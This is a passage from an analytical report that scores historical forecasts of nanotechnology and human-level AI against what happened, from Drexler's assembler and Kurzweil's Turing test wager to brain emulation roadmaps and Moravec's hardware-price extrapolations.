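On the scoring used here, nanotechnology has missed every predicted date that has passed, and the predicted route to AI was wrong. Drexler's chapter gives no AI date to score. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that AI would surpass people in 2020 was at least six years too early, and the institute's range of 2005 to 2020 has also passed. Still, 2020 was a much better guess for AI than "before 2015" was for nanotechnological war. Adding ten years for software to Drexler's 2017 date for a nanocomputer would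 have produced a forecast of 2027, which would look impressive today. But its accuracy would be accidental, because the nanocomputer it depended on still doesn't exist.

### Why is nanotechnology late?

Many chemists and physicists think that the assembler was a bad design. Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) objected that Drexler's followers imagined working with atoms as a model-maker works with parts. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) explained that this picture is wrong because, at the scale of molecules, friction with the surrounding fluid overwhelms inertia and random collisions constantly knock everything about. The molecular machines in cells work on different principles from clockwork, despite how they look in animations, and engineers who want to build at this scale may have to adopt those principles too. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist and pioneer of molecular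 self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew.

Drexler's supporters reply that nobody seriously tried. Chris Phoenix, CRN's director of research, wrote for Nanotechnology Now that timing depended much more on politics than technology, and that the work could be delayed by decades if the wrong people believed assemblers were impossible. In 2003 he had thought there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would come within three decades, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). That forecast stays open until 2033.

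The blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* gives the most detailed version of the funding explanation. It argues that Drexler assumed at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project, when by the 1980s none could. Private investors were no substitute, because the research might take 10 to 20 years and whoever built the first assembler would find it hard to keep the profits, since customers would use it to make better ones. The blogger once believed that a credible fear of terrorists developing nanotechnology in 2001 would have been enough to produce it, but changed their mind after reading about the Manhattan Project and watching the response to COVID-19.

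A third explanation is that the money existed but went elsewhere. The Foresight Institute says Drexler's vision helped launch the multi-billion-dollar US National Nanotechnology Initiative. Then in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarming article about the dangers of such technologies. By Foresight's account, the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, Richard Smalley, feared for its government funding and publicly opposed the assembler. Foresight is a party to this quarrel, so its account of Smalley's motives should be treated with some caution. But independent sources support the claim that research drifted away from the goal. The scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-maker, that the more design-driven approaches had grown "almost at random" from scattered researchers' achievements, because governments had reasons to fund short-term problems.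 GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) likewise found that the subject received little explicit attention in universities, though fields that might contribute to it were active.

 

The technical explanation seems the strongest of the three, because it accounts for what sympathetic researchers did. According to *Nanotechnology*, even people who were inspired by Drexler and saw the appeal of his machines ended up on "wet, stochastic and dirty" projects. Still, no government has paid for a large project to build an assembler, so nobody knows how far one would have got. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go.

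Funding later separated the two technologies. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* said that researchers understood the goal of nanotechnology better than the goal of AI, since nobody knew how to get a mind to extend itself. But it also predicted that AI would attract more resources in the 2010s as it became useful, and more still as it approached human ability. Developers can sell an unfinished AI system and use the income to pay for the next one, which they can't do with a partly built assembler.

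### Nanotechnology waits for AI

AI is now so far ahead that forecasting nanotechnology from AI makes more sense than the reverse. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a 2002 passage in which Nick Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He wrote that superintelligence would make progress in nanotechnology much faster, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them. He added that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

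This forecast keeps Drexler's argument that automated designers would speed up molecular engineering, but drops his argument that assemblers would supply the AI. It is also a deferred forecast, with AI as the anchor, so it needs a link between the two technologies and a lag between their arrivals. A superintelligent designer might quickly settle whether Drexler's machines could work, but somebody would still have to build the first one with existing laboratory tools, and in 1991 the Foresight Institute thought that tools determined the rate of progress.

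## What became of forecasts that tied AI to brain scanning and brain emulation?

Drexler wanted molecular machines to map a brain so that engineers could copy it. Other forecasters expected to get the map from better scanners. Some thought engineers would work out the brain's methods from the scans and write software that used them, which they called reverse engineering. Others counted on whole brain emulation, which needs an accurate copy of a brain but less understanding of how it thinks.

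### Kurzweil's case for 2029

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with people and a computer, and the computer passes if the judges can't reliably tell which one it is. Kurzweil explained his confidence in an essay, *Why I Think I Will Win*:

1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection does about 200 calculations a second. That makes 2×10¹⁶ operations per second, a speed computers would reach before 2020.
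2. Within 20 to 25 years, so between 2022 and 2027, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record it from the inside.
3. Engineers would work out from such recordings how the brain processes information, and this would give them the software.
4. A machine with both the hardware and the software would pass the Turing test by 2029.

This timetable leaves engineers little time to turn recordings of a brain into working software. They would have seven years if the scanners came in 2022 and two if they came in 2027.

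Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, adds a trend in brain scanning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument. Kurzweil wrote that fast hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence was even more critical. He claimed that the spatial and temporal resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that working models of the brain followed closely behind the data. He concluded that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially.

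Exponential growth gives a date only if we know how far there is to go. AI Impacts points out that in Kurzweil's argument, software develops "fast", but he doesn't measure this in years or compare it with hardware progress. His forecast therefore had a threshold for the computer but none for understanding the brain, which he considered more critical.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that a "complexity brake" stops understanding of the brain from keeping pace with data, because the more researchers learn, the more special cases they find and have to explain. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, only about half of which concern the brain, and concluded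 that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns.

Kurzweil's reply puts an upper limit on the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Allen and Greaves have been right so far about the pace of neuroscience. Still, Kurzweil had a point about AI. The program that defines a modern language model is short and repetitive, and most of the model's ability comes from training, so its developers didn't have to understand or design each circuit.

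| Kurzweil's claim | Predicted date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers reach 2×10¹⁶ operations per second | Before 2020 | On time for supercomputers, which got there by 2013 |
| Scanning resolution doubles every year | From 2005 on | Wrong |
| Blood-cell-sized scanners record the brain | 2022–2027 | Open for one more year, but no such scanner exists |
| Reverse engineering supplies the software | Before 2029 | AI developers took another route |
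| A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Passed in short versions, not yet under the wager's rules |

If scanners had become twice as good every year from 2005, they would have been about two million times better by 2026. Scanners that work on living people still can't show the connections between individual neurons. Researchers who want to see these connections have to slice dead tissue and photograph it with an electron microscope, as they did in the 1980s.

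### Has a computer passed the Turing test?

The best evidence that AI has passed the Turing test comes from experiments first reported in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave each interrogator a split screen with two chats, one with a person and one with a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to pick the person. They recruited 284 students and paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 came across as more human than the people did. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't simply careless.

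Both models' results depended on a detailed prompt, in which Jones and Bergen told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the models were given little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator, GPT-4.5's rate of being judged human fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps not as good at working out how to do so.

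Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators picked its replacement, GPT-5, 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. In the five-minute games, similar online participants had picked LLaMa 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but the drop could also be due to chance.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They concluded that claims of a pass were premature and suggested that short time limits might explain the earlier successes. The choice of model is at least as plausible an explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and even with a five-minute limit, Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook GPT-4o, a model similar to GPT-4-Turbo,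 for the human only 21% of the time when it had no persona.

A newer model did well without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right. With so few judges, however, their true rate of picking the person could still be about two in three. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges were also answering other people's questions, and each asked only about five of their own.

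The wager sets a much harder test. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges take it for a human, and
- when the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

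A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Two hours would give a judge plenty of time for tactics that Jones and Bergen's interrogators seldom tried. Those interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried standard tricks for breaking a chatbot's instructions. But the ranking condition means that even a computer indistinguishable from a person would sometimes fail by chance.

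The bet is still open at the end of 2026, and the $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil has held to a strict standard, though a looser one would have helped him. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

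Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence. Jones and Bergen doubt this, because their interrogators mostly judged style and personality, and a witness who didn't know something often seemed more human. A computer could therefore win him the bet without being human-level AI in this report's sense, or could reach human level and lose because it was bad at imitating a person. His forecast should be scored separately for the Turing test and for human-level AI. His date for the Turing test is likely to be right. 2029 also looks reasonable for human-level AI, which today's models are close to but have not reached.

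### The right date by the wrong route

Brain scanning contributed almost nothing to these models, and neuroscience contributed mainly old ideas. Artificial neural networks take their basic unit from a simplified 1943 description of a neuron. Studies of the cat's visual system around 1960 later influenced networks that recognise images, and neither idea required a detailed map of a brain.

Robert Wright recalls in a 2026 Fortune excerpt from his book *The God Test* that in 1983 he assumed, like most people in AI, that somebody would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Today's language models start their training with nothing like a dictionary. Kurzweil had expected engineers to find the brain's methods first and then program them, but training made much of that work unnecessary.

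Kurzweil's date can still be right, even though AI has come this far without brain scanners, because it depended on them less than it seemed to. Another forecaster in 2002 could have ignored the brain's workings and argued only that computers would match its speed by about 2020 and that the software, by whatever method, would take another ten years. Her date for AI would have been 2030, one year after Kurzweil's, but only his forecast needs the scanners, so the evidence favours hers. Kurzweil deserves credit for expecting computing power to matter so much and for allowing about the right amount of time after computers matched the brain's speed, but he was wrong about how that time would be spent.

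The wager can't distinguish between the two versions, because its rules let the computer use any technology except living neurons. Kurzweil now explains AI's progress in terms of computing. In an interview with TWiT, a podcast network, he said that a fixed sum buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939, that better software multiplies this further, and that these gains explain why language models didn't exist earlier.

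So a Turing test win in 2029 should make us trust Kurzweil's other dates only if they rest on the same part of the argument. His best-known date is 2045, for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. He chose it by estimating when the computing power produced each year would be a billion times that of all human brains. That forecast does rely on hardware, but AI Impacts could find no reason to set the threshold at a billion. By Kurzweil's own figures, the computing power added each year would already equal that of all human brains by the early 2030s. A Turing test win would not be evidence that a billion is the right threshold.

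### Putting a date on brain emulation

Whole brain emulation has a stronger link to AI, since a faithful copy of a person's brain would be as intelligent as that person, but it is difficult to predict when emulation will arrive.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, based on a workshop with specialists. They divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. They didn't know how much detail the model would need, so they estimated when $1 million would buy a fast enough computer for each of several levels of detail. If it was enough to record when each neuron fires, the computer would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which they expected by 2019. A detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour would need about 10²²,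 which they expected by 2033, and adding the cell's chemistry would need about 10²⁵, which they expected by 2044. These dates span 25 years and are for the computer alone.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the separate requirements into one forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the answer, and repeats this many times to see how the answers spread. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's model drew

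- the level of detail needed, which sets the required computing power;
- a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data;
- a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains would begin;
- the time from then until scanning succeeds, typically about ten years; and
- the time from the same starting year until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, with a much wider spread.

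The first three give a hardware date, and the last three give dates for scanning and neuroscience. An emulation needs all of them, so

emulation date = the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates

If a run has hardware ready in 2050, scanning in 2036 and neuroscience in 2061, the emulation arrives in 2061, when the last of the three is ready. A ten-year delay in scanning, to 2046, wouldn't change the arrival date.

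Half of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computing levelled off before it was powerful enough. Counting those as "never" would make the median later. The figures also assume that emulation is possible. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

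The shape of the computing curve affected the result most. Sandberg's main version used S-shaped curves, which followed the rapid growth after 2000 and then flattened out. Fitting exponential curves instead made the median 51 years later, at 2115. The exponential gave a later date, even though it assumes unlimited growth, because it followed the slower long-run trend and missed the recent speed-up. Using an older set of price data with S-shaped curves made the median only five years earlier, at 2059, although 51% of runs then never reached an emulation.

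Scanning seldom came last because Sandberg had assumed it would take about as long as the Human Genome Project, so we shouldn't conclude that hardware is the real obstacle. He called neuroscience the hardest part to estimate and thought there was probably no way to predict progress on it. He wrote that the model mostly combined his own guesses and that readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt". The model is mainly useful for showing what follows from a given set of guesses.

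One of those consequences is that years without visible progress may not mean much. When neuroscience is the last required technology to be ready, the breakthrough can come suddenly, after outsiders have long dismissed the field. Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, so $1 million might pay for a huge number of emulations as soon as the first one worked.

The model's forecast is still open, and fast progress in AI doesn't refute it, because it dates only one route to AI.

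### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, promised an emulation much sooner. At a TED conference in 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, and that if his team succeeded, they would send a hologram to talk to the audience. A simulation that could give a talk would itself be an AI, so his forecast had no lag between brain emulation and AI.

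In 2013 the European Commission made Markram's Human Brain Project one of its flagship research programmes. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus. Markram lost control of the project, which turned increasingly to brain atlases, shared databases and computing tools for other researchers. It cost about €600 million and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. The simulation he predicted is now at least seven years late.

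Markram's own group got no further than simulating a piece of rat cortex. The simulation, published in 2015, had about 31,000 neurons, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The group had to generate most of the wiring from statistical rules because nobody had mapped those connections. Of Sandberg's three requirements, Markram had a fast computer but lacked the scan and the neuroscience. In Sandberg's model, published early in the project, there was almost no chance of success before 2030.

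### How much of a brain can anyone map?

Researchers map every connection in a brain by cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing them with electron microscopes and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. They finished the first such map in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. The FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025, another group released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

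Mammal brains are much harder to map. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which is several hundred times larger than that sample, or a human brain, which is about a million times larger.

From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years. If that rate continued, researchers would map a mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human brain early in the next century. Two data points are a very poor basis for a trend, and a large project could easily beat this rate. But the rate is far slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil described, which would get researchers from a fly brain to a human brain in about 19 years.

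Money may matter more than the trend. Mapping one mouse brain with the methods of the early 2020s would cost billions of dollars, largely because people have to check and correct the software's tracing. The research organisation E11 Bio aims to cut this to about $100 million. Maximilian Schons, who led a 2025 review of brain emulation, has suggested that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He made both estimates conditional on somebody first emulating a much smaller brain, and he allowed for long delays.

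Emulating a brain also takes more than a wiring map. Biologists have had the worm's map for forty years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does, partly because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

People who expect brain maps to become cheap already assume some help from AI. Neural networks do most of the tracing today, and the cost can't fall far unless they take over most of the checking too. Sandberg's 2014 model also assumed that computer vision would interpret the scans, but it didn't include an AI that could do a neuroscientist's job. Such an AI might speed up the neuroscience, which was the step he found hardest to estimate. In his model, though, faster neuroscience would bring emulation forward only in the 35% of runs where neuroscience came last, and only until hardware or scanning became the limit.

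## Did cheap computer power bring AI on the predicted dates?

Kurzweil and Sandberg treated a fast computer as one of several requirements for AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought it was the requirement that determined how soon AI would arrive. From the 1970s on, he repeatedly estimated when computers would match the brain, and he later described how his estimates had changed, so we can trace how he pushed back his forecast over decades.

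### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its job fairly well, and he had experience of robot vision programs that did something similar. The calculation goes like this:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
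2. A vision program uses about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.
4. Machines that perform like people make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost $1,000.
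5. The price trend then gives the year when $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Moravec put the last of these in the 2020s. He reported that computer power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. According to his *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 Apple laptop in 1999 ran at just over 500 MIPS, or roughly 300 MIPS per $1,000. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes about 18 doublings, which would finish in 2017 if power doubled every year, in 2026 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2035 if it doubled every two years. His date therefore left room for some slowdown, but not for a return to the two-year doublings of the 1970s.

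Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is much less certain than the price trend. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), published alongside the article, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is specialised, flat tissue and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would put the threshold at 10¹² to 10¹³. When he instead calculated from the connections between small groups of cells in the cortex, he got 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, since one large neuron might compute as much as many small ones, but he accepted that the retina might be more or less efficient than other brain tissue. If computers double in power every 18 months, each factor of ten in the threshold moves the date by about five years.

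Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. When it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, its special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so a tenth or a hundredth would have fitted his estimate just as well.

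### How the forecast changed

The first versions were far more optimistic. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he estimated the brain did about 10¹² operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale project could build a machine that fast in ten years.

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) estimated the human brain's capacity by multiplying 40 billion neurons by a thousand changes of state per second. The result was about a million times the capacity of the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. Moravec thought $1 million would already buy a thousand machines nearly as good as a PDP-10, and that in ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, which would give only a hundredfold fall in ten, and he expected the remaining factor of ten to come from a boom in cheap processors.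 A later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), said human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

Neither AI nor the cheap computer power arrived on the predicted dates. By Moravec's later figures, $1,000 bought only 1 MIPS in 1990, roughly what he thought it bought in 1976. Computer power didn't fall to the price he predicted for 1986 until around 2001.

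| Forecast made | Threshold (operations per second) | Machine | Predicted hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s, roughly 10¹² | $1 million of processors | 1986 |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | Supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
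| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |

Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised the threshold tenfold, because he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. This should have made the date several years later. But computer prices had meanwhile begun to fall faster than he expected, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. A reader who saw only the dates might have taken their stability as a sign that the method was reliable. (Moravec's 2004 account gives the price in the 1980s forecast as $10,000, but the 1988 book has $1,000.)

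John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, had attacked the link from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much computing power. He thought that existing computers could probably do it if programmed well enough. He suggested testing the link on existing computers, since a program that lacks only speed will still get the right answer if given enough time. On Moravec's figures, an existing computer would take about nine hours to analyse one picture as thoroughly as a person does, so somebody should have been able to demonstrate such an analysis. McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false".

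According to Moravec's 1978 paper, part of the answer is that slow computers also slow down research. His program for steering a robot took several minutes to process each camera image, so a single test could take hours. He couldn't reasonably try many promising ideas because they would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower. On this view, faster machines help researchers find the missing programs as well as run them.

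### Did he predict AI for 2010?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec announce that his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Several readers objected, including Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who quoted the sentence he thought Yudkowsky had misread. In that sentence, Moravec predicted that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough to match a person before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030. The pseudonymous writer gwern made a similar point about Moravec's 1998 paper, which treats cheap hardware as something researchers need before the real work can start.

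The book's wording supports Christiano. It gives 2010 as the date for an expensive machine and doesn't say that AI would arrive with it. A heading on page 68 reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who skimmed the book to settle the matter, found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

The supercomputer came earlier than Yudkowsky's date of 2008. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at more than 10¹³ operations per second.

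Still, Moravec encouraged people to confuse the date for hardware with the date for AI. In his 2004 account he said he would explain how his expectations for human-level robotic intelligence had changed, then listed dates for hardware. In the 1998 commentary he said he was working towards "AI around 2020", which is no later than his date for the $1,000 computer. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected personal computers to need another 30 or 40 years to match the brain, and robots to have human intellectual abilities by 2040. He seems to have assumed a lag of zero to about ten years between hardware and AI, without ever estimating it.

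### Whose computer sets the pace?

Moravec's main evidence linking AI progress to computer power was that the power available to AI programs stalled for thirty years. Computers became far more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had less and less money for each machine, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to these programs doubled every year, and machines soon began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

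The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress in AI was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available. If it depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a much faster machine before 1990. Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford real supercomputers, apart from a few special cases such as chess. Some laboratories did have Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors, but these were hard to use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop computer.

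Moravec then worked through Hanson's suggestion with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. AI needs 100 million MIPS, so it arrives in about year 20. If funders dismiss seven eighths of the researchers and spend the savings on computers, it could arrive in year 17. If they keep only ten people and give each a supercomputer, it could arrive in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe ten people could make enough discoveries in that time, since research depends on trial and error and a good deal of luck.

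Hanson pointed out that the model therefore still needed to include how many successful trials AI would take, and how researchers and computers combine to produce them. If adding researchers never became less useful, he noted, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. I think Hanson's objection is the most damaging point in the exchange, because Moravec had now accepted that AI also required a certain number of discoveries, and we can't predict from the price of computers when researchers will make them.

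Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Many AI researchers avoided chess, vision and speech because these areas seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems that seemed to need knowledge, such as the many facts a program must have to use common sense. Progress in chess and vision was therefore weak evidence of progress in the other areas. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got huge computers, but thought speed was the limit for now.

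Both were partly right. Programs did need far more knowledge than researchers could type in by hand, but language models acquire that knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, which takes a great deal of computing power.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. (Kurzweil's figure of 2×10¹⁶ lies in between.) He estimated that the world's best supercomputer would reach the lower level between 2004 and 2008 and the upper level between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such a machine.

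These predicted hardware dates were about right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ by 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Bostrom's later article *When Machines Outsmart Humans* assumed a longer doubling time of two years and still predicted the upper level before 2019.

Bostrom made a separate forecast for the software, a "wild guess" that within 15 years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy its basic principles. He was less hopeful about backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, in which an algorithm works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections, and they have mostly not needed the neuroscience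 he was counting on.

His paper made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033, a date that has not yet passed. In 2008 he added that he gave this less than a 50% chance.

### When did $1,000 buy 10¹⁴ operations per second?

The answer depends on what counts as an operation. Most AI calculation now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts their speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation. For $1,000 in 2024 money, the best card did about 5×10¹¹ operations per second in 2008 and slightly more than 5×10¹³ in 2022. The 2022 figure is about half the threshold, but US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998, when Moravec wrote, and 2024, so $1,000 in 1998 money bought about 10¹⁴ operations per second by 2022.

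These are theoretical peak speeds for 32-bit numbers, and the price covers only the card. As Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes, AI training usually uses less precise numbers, which chips handle faster. At that lower precision, a gaming card probably reached the threshold a few years earlier.

Epoch AI tracks the specialised AI chips that companies buy, and measures their computing power in bit-operations. These chips did 5.6×10¹⁴ bit-operations per second per $1,000 in early 2023 and 1.4×10¹⁵ at the end of 2025, growing by an average of about 49% a year. If we count an operation on two 8-bit numbers as eight bit-operations, they passed Moravec's threshold around the start of 2024. If we count an operation on two 16-bit numbers as sixteen, they were still slightly short of it at the end of 2025.

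Measuring in Moravec's own unit, MIPS, gives a very different result, because he took his figures from tests of general-purpose processors. A processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, executes about 3×10¹¹ instructions per second. Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, thousands of times more than a $1,000 computer has.

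| What we count | Has $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ of it? |
|---|---|
| 32-bit operations per second, gaming card | Yes, by 2022 in 1998 dollars, but only about half in 2024 dollars |
| 8-bit operations per second, AI chips | Yes, around the start of 2024 |
| 16-bit operations per second, AI chips | Probably during 2026, if the trend held |
| General-purpose instructions per second | No, about 300 times too few |
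| Bytes of working memory | No, thousands of times too few |

GPU arithmetic seems the fairest measure, since AI programs use it and it suits the image processing from which Moravec derived his threshold. By that measure, cheap computer power arrived when he predicted, though his 1988 forecast, which used a lower threshold of 10¹³, was too cautious. A $1,000 graphics card reached that threshold around 2017, about 13 years early.

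However, the trend he extrapolated didn't continue. Between 2008 and 2022, the speed that a dollar bought doubled only about every two years, not every 12 months as in the late 1990s. The predicted date held only because of a switch to a different kind of chip. The commentator Dan Clemmensen had suggested in 1998 that the cheap machine might not be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example of useful specialisation, but thought its advantage might be "fleeting".

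### How much of the credit belongs to hardware?

A $1,000 graphics card matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2022, and AI came close to human level within the next four years. This close timing depends on the price he chose. Supercomputers passed the same threshold by 2005, and human-level AI hasn't followed in the 21 years since. Moravec settled on $1,000 because he thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to making one artificial person. Developers have since spent far more than that on training a single model, which millions of people can then use. Since his reason for the price was wrong, some of the agreement between the dates is luck.

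He foresaw part of this. In the 1998 paper he imagined factories whose computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, would learn from large collections of examples and copy the results into every robot. But he predicted a date only for the cheap computer inside the robot, not for the large one that would train it.

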